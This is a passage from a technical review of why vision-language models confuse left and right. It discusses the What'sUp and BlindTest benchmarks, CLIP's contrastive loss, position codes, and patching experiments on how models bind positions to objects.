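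What'sUp, the benchmark by Kamath and colleagues, removes this shortcut. They took 820 photographs of household objects from a tripod, in 205 sets of four, changing as little as possible except the placement of the objects. In one half, an object is on, under, left of or right of a piece of furniture. In the other half, one object is left of, right of, in front of or behind another on a black tabletop. For each photograph, a model picks one of four captions that differ only in the preposition.

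A guesser gets 1/16 or 6.3% of the pairs with opposite prepositions right, and 1/256 or 0.4% of the whole sets. Some of the original scores were:

| Tested on What'sUp in 2023 | Photographs (%) | Furniture pairs (%) | Tabletop pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (sample of 100 items) | 100.0 | – | – |
| BLIP, further trained to answer questions | 47.8 | 44.2 | 21.1 |
| X-VLM, further trained on Flickr30K | 44.3 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
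| NegCLIP | 34.4 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

None of the 18 models got more than 2.9% of the complete sets right in either half. CLIP's pair scores are below chance because it tends to give the same caption the higher score for both photographs. X-VLM, which was also trained on boxes drawn around objects, had the highest average score when Kamath and colleagues included two further tests built from existing photographs.

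They then tried to fix this by training CLIP further on four million captions with spatial prepositions, along with a copy of each that had the preposition reversed. Adding reversed captions alone evidently didn't teach the model the difference. The loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the reversed captions, and the model rated the true and reversed captions about equally likely. By the formula above, an even split between two captions gives a loss of only 0.69, so the model was doing worse than guessing between them.

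### A small world in which the loss works

The same loss can teach left and right under favorable conditions. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small image and text encoders on "images" of ten pixels in a line. Each object fills one pixel, and a number gives its category. Captions have the form "17 is on the left of 19".

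In a typical run, 15 of the 20 categories appeared together in pairs during training, and the other five appeared only alone. The models still learned to pick the correct caption for pairs of these five. Training on more categories improved this ability considerably, while more varied positions made little difference. The result also held in images of 4 by 4 pixels, where one model reached 98% on unseen pairs.

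The training data are very different from web captions. Every two-object caption includes the relation, and every pair of objects appears in both orders. A random batch of 50 would contain about five pairs of reversed scenes.

To find out how the models do it, Yamamoto and colleagues reduced the image encoder to a single attention layer with four heads, which are attention units that work in parallel. The summary vector comes from an extra "class token" that collects information from the pixels. If e stands for a token's content and p for its position code, the score that determines how much the class token c attends to pixel j is, apart from minor terms,

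(e_c + p_c)ᵀ W (e_j + p_j) = e_cᵀWe_j + e_cᵀWp_j + p_cᵀWe_j + p_cᵀWp_j

where W is a learned matrix. The term e_cᵀWp_j depends only on where the pixel lies. In one head it increased steadily from left to right, so the object on the right got more attention whichever object it was. The other heads favored the left. The summary vector could therefore combine the same two objects differently depending on their order. Models that failed on new pairs had no such gradient. When the researchers removed the term from a successful model, it still recognized which objects were present, but its accuracy on their order dropped to about 50%.

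The text encoder also matters. When every caption said "left", it only had to register which object came first. When the researchers added captions with "right", "17 is on the left of 19" and "19 is on the right of 17" described the same image, so the encoder had to combine the order of the objects with the relation word. A one-layer text encoder failed at this, but a two-layer one succeeded. CLIP's text encoder has twelve layers, so having too few is unlikely to be its problem.

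### Lost in the summary vector, or out of the score's reach?

A caption score at chance could mean that CLIP's image vector doesn't contain the direction, or that it does but the similarity score doesn't respond to it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, separated these possibilities in ten encoders, including several versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2. They compared the vector z(I) of an image with the vector z(FI) of its mirror image:

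z⁻ = ½ (z(I) − z(FI))

Whatever the two vectors share, such as the identity of the objects, cancels out, leaving only what mirroring changes. On the left–right photographs of What'sUp, a probe trained on z⁻ was right for 77–99% of images, depending on the encoder, while one trained on the whole vector was right for 65–94%. But when the researchers used the encoders to score the left and right versions of a photograph against a caption, the correct version scored higher 50.2% of the time on average.

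The geometry explains the gap. The difference between an image's scores for the two captions is z · (t_left − t_right), where z is the image vector and the t's are the caption vectors. If the image vectors for "left" and "right" differ only along a direction at right angles to t_left − t_right, the score difference is the same for both. In all ten encoders the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine no larger than 0.08 in absolute value. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for wording that would work better. Nine encoders remained near chance, and for the tenth the best captions typically reached 68%.

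The researchers got a different result with 300 sets of four images, which they made by pasting two objects on a plain background and moving them around each other in steps of 90 degrees. The summary vector showed almost perfectly whether the objects lay side by side or one above the other (99.8–100%), but on nine of the ten encoders, no classifier they tried could reliably use it to tell which object was on which side. The patch features from which the encoder computes the summary still held this information, since a fixed formula applied to them identified the full relation in 81–99% of cases, where chance is 25%.

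In the furniture photographs of What'sUp, one object moves while the rest of the scene stays the same, so the summary vector may only need to encode that something is on the left side of the picture. In the composites, both places are always occupied, so the vector has to encode which object is in which place. Probes on the summary vector were also at chance (48–53%) for a collection of more cluttered photographs. The evidence that the summary vector preserves direction is therefore limited to simple photographs.

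Mostajabdaveh and Zhou then tested whether better captions would solve the problem. They trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 images, varying the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation, up to 100%. Left–right accuracy averaged 50.0%, with no upward trend. Even when every caption stated a relation, the vectors for "left" and "right" captions had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Adding the exact left–right counterpart of each image to its batch didn't help either; results were 47–53%.

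These failures show that a lack of reversed scenes can't be the whole explanation. The one-dimensional models succeeded after about 22 million training examples, counting repetitions, and the 24 models failed after 29 million. But the one-dimensional models had only 20 objects and ten positions to learn, while the 24 also had to learn to recognize objects in photographs. None of these experiments supplied reversed scenes on the scale of CLIP's original training, so it is still unknown whether that many would be enough.

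### Can one space hold both objects and relations?

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite a more pessimistic paper, *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), in which Kang, Song and colleagues argue that no joint space of image and text vectors can represent both the objects in an image and their spatial relations, however well it is trained. The argument assumes that all vectors have length 1, cosine similarity is the only measure of a match, each concept has one representative image, and encoders place every vector in the ideal position.

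The proof starts with an image that contains objects x and y. Its vector i(x, y) should be close to those of x and y alone, and far from those of all other objects. If the object vectors are spread evenly, so that they add up to roughly zero, the best position is

i(x, y) = (i(x) + i(y)) / ‖i(x) + i(y)‖

This sum is the same in either order. The arrangement can add only a small correction e, because two images of the same objects should remain more similar than images of different objects.

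Next, take three images of a cup and a plate. In the first, both are in the left half of the picture, with the cup to the left of the plate. In the second, both are in the left half but in reverse order. In the third, both are in the right half, with the cup again to the left of the plate. Captions t₁ and t₂ say that the cup and the plate are in the left half, and t₃ says that the cup is left of the plate. Moving each image as far as possible toward its true captions and away from its false ones gives corrections proportional to

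e₁ = t₁ + t₂ + t₃,  e₂ = t₁ + t₂ − t₃,  e₃ = −t₁ − t₂ + t₃

The first image shares its location with the second and its relation with the third, so e₁ should have a positive dot product with both e₂ and e₃. But e₃ = −e₂, so the two dot products can't both be positive.

The proof's definition of "ideal" is stricter than necessary. It requires false captions to push images away as strongly as true ones pull them closer, but a model can work as long as true captions score higher than false ones. Suppose t₃ is at right angles to t₁ and t₂, and false captions have no effect on an image's position. Then e₁ = t₁ + t₂ + t₃, e₂ = t₁ + t₂ and e₃ = t₃, up to scale. The first image resembles both of the others, as required, and each caption still scores higher with the images it describes. The proof therefore does not rule out every useful arrangement of the vectors.

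Yamamoto and colleagues' models also recognized both objects and their order in a joint space with cosine similarity. Their captions never mentioned absolute location, so the models aren't a strict counterexample to the proof. The first step of the proof may be the more informative part for real encoders, because adding up object vectors is an easy way to match most captions and leaves only a small correction for the arrangement.

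### What the patch features keep

The training task is a good explanation for the failures of CLIP's own score, including on the position captions made from MMVP, where ten encoders did about as well as guessing. But the contrastive loss isn't solely responsible. CoCa, which was trained to write captions as well as match them, scored 29.4% on What'sUp, slightly below the smaller CLIP model. With either method, a model can learn little about left and right from captions that rarely mention them.

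A full vision-language model works from the patch features instead of the score, and these can reveal direction even when the score doesn't. The formula that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou applied to them is simple. For an object whose name has the text vector t, it computes

m(t) = (1/N) Σ_j x_j (p_j · t)

where p_j is the feature vector of patch j, N is now the number of patches, and x_j runs from −1 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right. The more the patches that match the name "cup" lie to the right, the higher the value, so comparing the values for "cup" and "plate" shows which is on the left. In a search through 118,287 photographs, adding this comparison to the usual score raised accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96% at ranking an image with the correct left–right arrangement above images of the same kinds of object in reverse.

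Kang and colleagues got a similar result by training a small network on the similarities that an unchanged CLIP gives between every image patch and every caption word. Its accuracy on What'sUp was 62.6%, compared with 30.5% for CLIP's own score. This network used fixed random values in place of CLIP's output for relation words, and without that replacement accuracy was 48.6%. A network that received only the two summary vectors scored 25.4%, which is chance.

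The language model in a vision-language model can learn this kind of comparison from questions and answers about images, without relying on how CLIP's text encoder represents "left". LLaVA-1.5 evidently did so for the What'sUp pairs that CLIP failed on. The contrastive loss is therefore not enough to explain why such a model confuses left and right in a clear photograph. The cause may lie in how the language model connects positions with objects.

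## How a model decides which object is on the left

A photograph of a cup to the left of a plate contains nearly the same patches as its mirror image, but in different places. To answer a question about which object is on the left, a vision-language model has to track where each patch lies and connect those positions with the two objects named. Researchers have tested both steps by altering a model's internal numbers and checking whether its answer changes.

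### Learned and rotary position codes

A learned absolute position code is a table with one vector for each position in the patch grid. The encoder adds the matching vector to each patch's content once, before the first attention layer, so every patch includes information about its position from the start. InternVL3, a family of open models, has such a table for a grid of 32 by 32 patches.

A rotary code acts inside the attention layers instead of adding anything to the patch. These layers compute a query vector and a key vector for every patch, and the dot product of patch A's query with patch B's key determines how much information flows from B to A. Before the encoder takes this product, the rotary code rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its patch's position.

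Suppose the vectors have two components, the rotation is 30° per column, A's query is (1, 0) and B's key is (0, 1). Without rotation they are 90° apart. If A is in column 4, its query turns by 120°. If B is in column 5, its key turns by 150°, which leaves the vectors 120° apart, with a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5. If B is in column 3 instead, its key turns by only 90°, the vectors are 60° apart, and the dot product is 0.5. With w for the column number, the rule is

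score = cos(90° + 30° · (w_B − w_A))

Position affects the score only through B's distance and direction from A, so moving both patches ten columns to the right doesn't change it. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, ignoring a scaling factor, so B's weight relative to the other patches is 2.7 times as large when B is just left of A as when it is just right. The score also depends on the patches' content. If the query and key pointed the same way before rotation, the score would be cos 30° = 0.87 on either side and couldn't be used to tell left from right. Training therefore has to produce vectors whose scores differ between the two sides.

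The encoder splits the many components of real query and key vectors into pairs and rotates each pair at its own rate. In the two-dimensional version, the angle depends on the patch's column for some pairs and on its row for others. Qwen2.5-VL applies this rotation in every layer of its encoder, and Qwen3-VL combines it with a learned table of position embeddings.

A learned position table and a rotary code make position available at different stages. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues gave models images of three colored squares in a row and trained a probe at each encoder layer to tell whether a feature vector came from the left, middle or right square. In Gemma 3, whose encoder has a learned table, the probe was always right, even before the first attention layer. In Qwen2-VL, which has only a rotary code, the probe was right 29% of the time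 before the first attention layer, about chance, but 91% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 10. A rotary code does not affect the features until attention has moved information between patches.

### Mirroring the encoder's code

Left–right accuracy falls to chance when researchers remove the horizontal part of the encoder's code, so models need that part. This doesn't prove the code sets the direction of the answer, because many kinds of damage would also reduce accuracy to chance. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, from November 2026, Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the code instead of removing it. For a grid W columns wide, they replaced each patch's column number w with W − 1 − w and left every pixel unchanged. In a grid of 16 columns, column 4 becomes 11 and column 5 becomes 10, so a patch that was just right of another now has the code of a patch just left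 of it. In the example above, its score changes from −0.5 to 0.5.

They then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when they actually flipped the photograph. The questions came from CV-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from a team that again included Tong. It has 383 questions on whether one object is left or right of another and 267 on whether one is above or below another. Each of these questions has two options. The benchmark also includes questions on counting and depth.

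| Model | Correct on original photograph (%) | Original answer matches flipped-photograph answer (%) | Answer with mirrored encoder code matches it (%) | Answers changed by mirroring encoder code (%) | Answers changed by mirroring language-model positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1 | 8.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2 | 6.3 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1 | 19.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 2.5 |
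| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1 | 46.0 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.2 | 8.6 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 1.2 |

The last two columns include only questions the model had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph, which left 186 to 344 questions per model.

The researchers base their main conclusion on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B. In these models, mirroring the position code produced the same answer as flipping the photograph on 84.3–93.2% of questions. Much of this agreement follows from the encoder's design. Apart from the position code, the encoder processes a patch almost the same way wherever it lies, so mirroring the codes is close to moving the patches themselves. But flipping the photograph also reverses the content of each patch, such as the direction a cup's handle points, and the models could have relied on such cues.

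The researchers flipped the pixels but gave the image patches the positions they had before the flip. Each model's answer then differed from the one it gave for the flipped photograph on most questions: 84.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91.4% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 76.0% in InternVL3-2B. The answers therefore mostly followed the patches' position codes rather than their content.

The effect is concentrated in a few layers. Only four of the 32 layers in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder let every patch attend to the whole image. The other 28 restrict attention to small windows. In the 7B model, mirroring the code in just the four global layers changed 95.4% of the answers, as many as mirroring it in all 32, while mirroring it in the 28 window layers changed 6.7%. Mirroring it in only the last layer, which is one of the four, changed 72.5%. The small effect of the window layers is unsurprising because they can compare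 only patches in the same window, but the architecture gives no reason to expect such a large effect from the last layer. The experiment identifies the layers whose rotations affect the answer, but the direction may first appear in other layers.

### How much of the effect is disturbance?

With only two options, a model that becomes confused will also change many of its answers, and each change counts as a switch to the opposite side. Qwen2.5-VL-3B tends to answer "left". Under the mirrored code, all of its correct "right" answers became "left", but only 62.2% of its correct "left" answers became "right", so part of its result comes from that tendency. A preference for "left" can't explain why 92.8% of the "left" answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 85.5% in InternVL3-2B became "right".

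Cui, Yang and colleagues also rearranged the columns of the code in ways that don't mirror the image. Swapping the left and right halves of the code changed 77.6–84.0% of the answers, nearly as many as mirroring did in some models. The swap reverses the order of two objects in opposite halves but usually keeps the order of two objects in the same half. In the three Qwen models, it changed more answers when it reversed the order, as expected. In InternVL3-2B, it changed 82.6% of answers when it reversed the order and 96.8% when the order stayed the same. That would make sense if InternVL3-2B relies heavily on which half of the picture contains the object in question, because the swap always moves an object to the other half.

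Randomly rearranging the code somewhat better separates the effect of object order from the effect of disturbing the code. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random rearrangements changed 31% of answers when they happened to keep the order of the two objects and 62% when they reversed it. Across the four models tested this way, the difference was 18.9–31.0 percentage points. The answer therefore tends to follow the order of the objects in the code, but scrambling the code changes many answers even when that order is kept.

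What'sUp makes a confused model easier to recognize because the model can answer "on" or "under" as well as "left" or "right". Mirroring the encoder's code turned 72.1–94.9% of the left–right answers into the opposite side. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest figure, and its other 27.9% became "on" or "under". When random rearrangements changed the Qwen models' answers, the share that became the opposite side was mostly below the one-third expected from guessing among the three other options. So these models switch to the opposite side when the altered code still represents an orderly picture, and otherwise they mostly make mistakes.

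The mirrored code also changed answers in tasks with no fixed options. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw a box around an object described by its side, such as the dog on the left, when the picture contained a similar object on the other side. With the mirrored code, its box matched the one it drew for the flipped photograph in 57.3% of cases, compared with 3.8% without the change. When asked to read a single printed word under the mirrored code, the two Qwen2.5-VL models never got it right, but about a third of their answers began with the word's last letters in reverse order. The models' accuracy at counting objects fell by 15.6 and 18.3 points with the mirrored code, although flipping the actual photograph left it unchanged. The mirrored code evidently damages the image content as well as moving it.

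None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't establish how much larger models depend on the encoder's code.

### The language model's own positions

Visual tokens receive new positions when they enter the language model. Qwen2.5-VL assigns them separate row and column numbers, while InternVL3 numbers all tokens in a single sequence. In every model and image format tested, mirroring these numbers along the horizontal axis changed at most 2.8% of the left–right answers that had been correct for both photographs.

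This is weak evidence about Qwen2.5-VL, because its language model uses only the slowest rotations for the column. In an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring changes each angle by at most 0.0062 radians, or about a third of a degree. The result for InternVL3-2B is stronger evidence, because the same edit turned its vectors by 18° on average and still changed only 2.5% of the answers. Feeding the tokens to the language model in mirrored order, with their numbers unchanged, also had little effect, changing 2.3–2.9% of all left–right answers in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3% of the initially consistent ones in Qwen3-VL-4B.

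The language model can still use positions, however. After Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the horizontal part of the encoder's code, only 47 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 44 from InternVL3-2B were still consistent. Mirroring both the numbers and the order in the language model changed about 30% of these answers. They also cut images into two halves that InternVL3-2B encoded separately, so that only the language model had information about which side each half came from. Accuracy on left–right questions dropped from 73.1% to 66.7%, and swapping the halves lowered it further.

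These results bear on a common explanation for spatial errors, which Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) give in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*. They argue that turning an image into a one-dimensional sequence of patches discards the two-dimensional structure needed for spatial reasoning. But the sequence keeps that structure if each token already records its position in the image. They did find that encoders trained with other objectives, and two-dimensional position codes, can improve results on several benchmarks. Cui, Yang and colleagues point out that the two-dimensional codes helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

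The design of the language model's position code can also affect training, even if a trained model hardly uses it for left and right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared different designs in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* and recommend using the full range of rotation speeds for position. Qwen2.5-VL doesn't use the full range for columns.

### Do long visual tokens drown the position signal?

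*Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why a language model might neglect its position code. In LLaVA-1.5, the vectors for visual tokens have a much larger norm (length) than those for words, and the paper argues that this suppresses the effect of position. In support, it reports that randomly shuffling the visual tokens barely changed the model's accuracy on CV-Bench.

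It is unclear how a vector's length would suppress a rotary code. Rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length, so a longer key magnifies the effects of content and position equally. The language model in LLaVA-1.5 also rescales every vector before each attention layer. Length could still matter indirectly, because each layer adds its output to the original vector rather than the rescaled copy. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45°, but one of length 10 by less than 6°. Long visual tokens might therefore change very little as the language model processes them.

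As a test, Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens scaled down to the length of word vectors. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3% on their synthetic layout questions and from 56.6% to 59.9% on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, which includes counting. On synthetic questions that identified objects by color, accuracy rose by 8.4 points for the position of one object and 5.4 points for the relation between two. On those that identified objects by shape, it rose by 0.4 points for single positions and fell by 1.6 points for relations. Scaling may also have made training easier in ways unrelated to position, since accuracy on general questions about photographs improved slightly.

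The researchers got a larger gain on the synthetic questions, reaching 64.8% accuracy, when they also gave the language model features from the encoder's intermediate layers. Accuracy on relations between objects identified by shape was then 6.4 points higher than the original model's. The researchers think these features supply more spatial detail and make the language model depend less on its position code.

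A simpler explanation for the shuffling result is that the tokens already contain their positions when they leave the encoder, so a model that can get the layout from them doesn't need their order. The language model's position code still has some effect. Cui, Yang and colleagues note that the same shuffle sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic test that offered no shortcuts. In InternVL3-2B, they found that mirroring only the position numbers changed 20.5% of the few consistent answers that remained after the encoder's horizontal code was removed. They didn't measure the length of the tokens, so their experiments can't rule out that token length weakens the signal.

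*From Bias to Balance* (2025) found a different problem with the language model's position code. When the study placed identical visual information at different locations in an image, models often gave inconsistent answers, even though the encoder recognized the content reliably wherever it was. The study attributes the inconsistency to the rotary position code, which gives tokens at different positions unequal influence. If that is right, the length of the token vectors doesn't completely cancel the position code's effect.

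### Errors that ignore the question's objects

Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B still get more than a quarter of the left–right questions wrong, so if direction reaches the language model, these errors must have another cause. Cui, Yang and colleagues repeated all 650 CV-Bench relation questions with the two objects exchanged. A model that answers that the cup is left of the plate should also answer that the plate is right of the cup. In 64–93% of the errors on left–right and up–down questions, depending on the model and the axis, the model gave the same relation both times, which means it had not attached the relation to the objects in the question.

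A prior would produce this pattern, and 64.3% of the errors matched the model's answer to a blank image. But with only two options, many answers will match by coincidence, so we need to compare the errors with the model's correct answers. On left–right questions, 93.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's errors matched its blank-image answer, compared with 62.5% of its correct answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 65.8% and 49.9%. In InternVL3-2B, and on up–down questions in all three models, errors matched no more often than correct answers did. The prior therefore convincingly explains many left–right errors in the Qwen2.5-VL models, but not the errors in general.

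The exchange test can't determine what causes the remaining errors. The model might encode both positions but attach them to the wrong objects, or it might fail to locate one of the objects. Its answer might also depend only on which half of the picture contains the cup, regardless of where the plate is. If both objects are in the right half, such a model will answer "right" whichever object the question is about. InternVL3-2B's response to the half-grid shift fits this last possibility, although the researchers didn't test it directly.

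### An order signal spread over the background

Researchers use activation patching to find out how models bind positions to objects. They run the model on two inputs, copy some of its internal vectors from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Cui, Prakash and colleagues applied this to images of three colored squares in a row or column. The model had to name the color of the square on a given side of the middle one, which required binding a color to a position.

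The first experiment replaced the vector at the end of the question, from which the model produces its answer, with the corresponding vector from a run on another image. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this had no effect in layers 0 to 19 of the language model. In layers 20 to 22, the answer changed to the color of the square in the current image at the position that was correct in the other image. If the other question was about the third square, for example, the model named the color of the third square in its own image. From layer 23 on, it named the color from the other image. The model evidently selects a position in the order first and then looks up the color there.

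The next experiment traced the order to the encoder. Suppose an image shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the question asks for the color to the left of green. The researchers took a second image with the squares in reverse order. They copied its visual tokens for red into the left side of the first image and its tokens for blue into the right side. This kept the colors in place but gave red the features of a square on the right and blue the features of a square on the left.

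Replacing only the tokens that covered the squares didn't reliably change the answer. Also replacing the whole strip of background above and below each square switched the answer from red to blue. A probe trained to recognize the left, middle and right squares gave the empty background in line with each square the same label as the square. A model can therefore get an object's place in the order from tokens that don't show the object.

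The language model has a second mechanism that can partly make up for missing order information from the vision encoder. Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed that information but kept the colors by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-colored square alone in the center of an image, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the chance level of 33%. Patching only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, so the language model must have worked out the order itself and stored it in those tokens.

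In one version, the researchers shifted the squares to one side, which let them distinguish a square's absolute position in the picture from its place in the order. The encoder's signal contained both, while the language model's contained almost only the order.

Unlike the other four models in the study, Pixtral-12B seemed to get little information about order from its encoder. Patching whole strips worked only in layers 8 to 17 of its language model, where the backup mechanism operates. Pixtral named the correct color for only 55% of the images with squares, compared with 98–100% for the other models. Relying on the language model alone for order may seriously reduce accuracy.

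To find out whether the encoder's signal also matters in ordinary photographs, the researchers strengthened it. They added a multiple of each probe's direction to every visual token:

token ← token + α · (probe direction)

The edit can be made without knowing where the objects are or what the question is. The researchers used photographs from COCO and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the two options in both orders, so chance was 25%. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the best single value of α corrected 42.6% of the failures, compared with 13.1% for random directions. The headline figure of 54.5% comes from choosing the best α separately for each question, which requires knowing the answer.

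In a fairer test, the researchers chose α using some of the failures and applied it to others. The edit corrected 32% of the left–right failures and 38% of the up–down failures, compared with 16% and 19% for random directions. The advantage was smaller in Gemma 3, where the edit corrected 22% of left–right failures and random directions corrected 17%. When applied to all the questions, the edit also made some of Qwen2-VL-2B's correct answers wrong, though only about a third as many as step-by-step prompting did. A weak order signal from the encoder appears to cause some binding errors in photographs, but amplifying it left most of the errors in the fairer test uncorrected.

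### Target and reference

To answer "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?", a model has to identify both objects' positions and also which object is the target, the one it must locate (the cup), and which is the reference (the plate). *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) tested these requirements separately by exchanging either the objects' positions in the image or their roles in the question, and used pair scoring. On What'sUp, LLaVA-1.6 with a Mistral language model got 88.9% of single questions right, but only 78.3% of the pairs with exchanged positions and 81.0% of those with exchanged roles.

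The researchers then traced how positions reach the answer in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. They used pairs of images in which the two objects had swapped places, copied vectors from the run on one image into the run on the other, and recorded where this restored the first image's answer. Copying worked best at the image tokens in early and middle layers, at the question's words for the two objects, such as "cup" and "plate", in middle layers, and at the final token before the answer in late layers. Information about position therefore passes from the image to the words of the question before the model answers.

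For a closer look at those words, Song and colleagues estimated what they call location IDs. They averaged the vectors of all objects in a given position, after subtracting the average for objects of the same color and shape, so that mainly the position remained. The difference v = ID_right − ID_left is then an axis from left to right, and the model's information about the two objects can be summarized as

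m = (h_target − h_reference) · v

where h is the vector at an object's name, adjusted in the same way. If the cup has a value of 0.8 along this axis and the plate −0.5, then m = 1.3 and the cup is on the right. With the roles exchanged, the same two values give −1.3, for a plate on the left.

Swapping the location IDs at the two names, with the image and question unchanged, reversed up to 75.0% of answers in LLaVA-1.6, 93.8% in InternVL3.5 and 87.5% in Pixtral. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. The swap also worked when the models read a written description of the scene instead of an image, reversing up to 53.6%, 87.0% and 82.3% of answers, respectively. Apparently, comparing positions at the objects' names is a general ability of the language model, and the image only supplies the locations.

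An object's role, as target or reference, has a separate direction. To find it, the researchers took each object's vector when it was the target, subtracted its vector when it was the reference, and averaged the differences over many objects. The target usually comes first in a question, so they included questions that name the reference first ("Relative to the plate, is the cup on the left or right?") to keep the result from reflecting word order alone. Weakening this direction lowered the models' preference for the correct answer more than random changes did.

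Strengthening this direction made the models somewhat more consistent on What'sUp photographs, although the researchers had estimated it from synthetic scenes. LLaVA-1.6 correctly answered 73.9% of the pairs with exchanged roles, up from 70.6%, while Pixtral rose from 69.1% to 72.3% and InternVL3.5 from 96.1% to 96.6%. With written descriptions, the gains ranged from 2.2 to 8.8 percentage points.

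The patching experiments included only pairs that the models had answered correctly, so they are better evidence of how binding succeeds than of why it fails. In LLaVA-1.6, strengthening the role direction reduced the number of inconsistent pairs by only about a ninth. Most of the model's inconsistency on photographs must have another cause, or a cause that adding a single direction can't correct.

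## Shapes and grids that the encoder keeps and the answer loses

Attaching a relation to the wrong object can't explain every layout error. The leading models of 2024 often miscounted the rows of an empty grid and sometimes misjudged whether two identical circles touched, though neither drawing has named objects to mix up. Researchers can generate thousands of such drawings with known answers and train probes on them, which helps them find where a model loses layout information.

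### BlindTest

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a benchmark inspired by eye exams. The researchers made new drawings because models may have seen existing exams on the web, and because GPT-4o already did well on eye charts, where each symbol stands alone. In BlindTest, the shapes overlap, touch or lie close together. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question in two wordings.

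| Task | Chance (%) | Mean of four models (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the intersections of two bent lines (0, 1 or 2) | 33.33 | 56.84 | 75.36 |
| Tell whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.00 | 86.70 | 93.62 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.77 | 79.36 | 87.88 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.00 | 39.44 | 66.46 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.00 | 30.99 | 77.71 |
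| Count nested squares | 25.00 | 74.99 | 92.08 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.55 | 47.35 | 74.26 |
| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 33.33 | 48.90 | 58.19 |
| Average | 24.00 | 58.07 | 77.84 |

The table has eight rows for seven tasks because circles and pentagons have separate scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on every task except the two-circle one, where Gemini 1.5 Pro led. The researchers expected humans to score 100%.

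On two of the tasks, comparison with chance makes the models look better than they were. The circle drawings use sixteen distances: five where the circles overlap, one where they just touch, and ten where they are apart. A model that always answered "no" would score 63% or 69%, depending on whether touching counts, so GPT-4o's 75.91% is only a modest improvement. In the counting task, the drawings contain five to nine circles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 20.25%, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "five". When it miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the Olympic logo, whose five rings overlap in the same two-row arrangement. All four models counted five circles with at least 83% accuracy, but with six circles every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped to nearly zero, so the task measures in large part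 how strongly the models expect five circles.

### Words in the cells and space between the shapes

The grids have three to ten rows and columns, in 22 sizes, and an answer is correct only if it gives the right number of both. Half of the grids are empty and half have a random English word in every cell. The four models averaged 34.37% accuracy on the empty grids and 47.35% overall, so they averaged about 60% on the grids with words. With words in the cells, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.13% to 53.03%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 59.84% to 88.68%. Wrong answers were often off by only one or two. The models counted columns more accurately than rows, at 70.53% against 60.83%.

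The lines already show the size of the grid, so the words add no information about it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that grids with text are more familiar, because tables in documents are rarely empty. The words may also help by making the cells different from one another. In an empty grid, many visual tokens have nearly the same content, and only position distinguishes them. With a word in each cell, a model can read the words row by row and count the rows of text.

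Extra space helped too. When the researchers put one to three spaces between the letters of a word, every model got better at naming the circled letter, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95%. Moving the overlapping shapes apart raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. GPT-4o gained 22 points on pentagons, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which tends to answer "five", didn't improve consistently. On the maps, using paths with fewer turns raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 30 points and GPT-4o's by only 2.

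These gains make it unlikely that the models misunderstood the questions or, in most cases, couldn't count that high. They don't show where the detail is lost. Shapes close together share patches, so the encoder may blur them. The language model may also be worse at separating neighboring shapes when it processes the tokens.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best models now avoid most of these errors. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B (2026) include results on BlindTest, which they list as "VLMsAreBlind".

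| Model | ByteDance Seed's figures (%) | Qwen's figures (%) |
|---|---|---|
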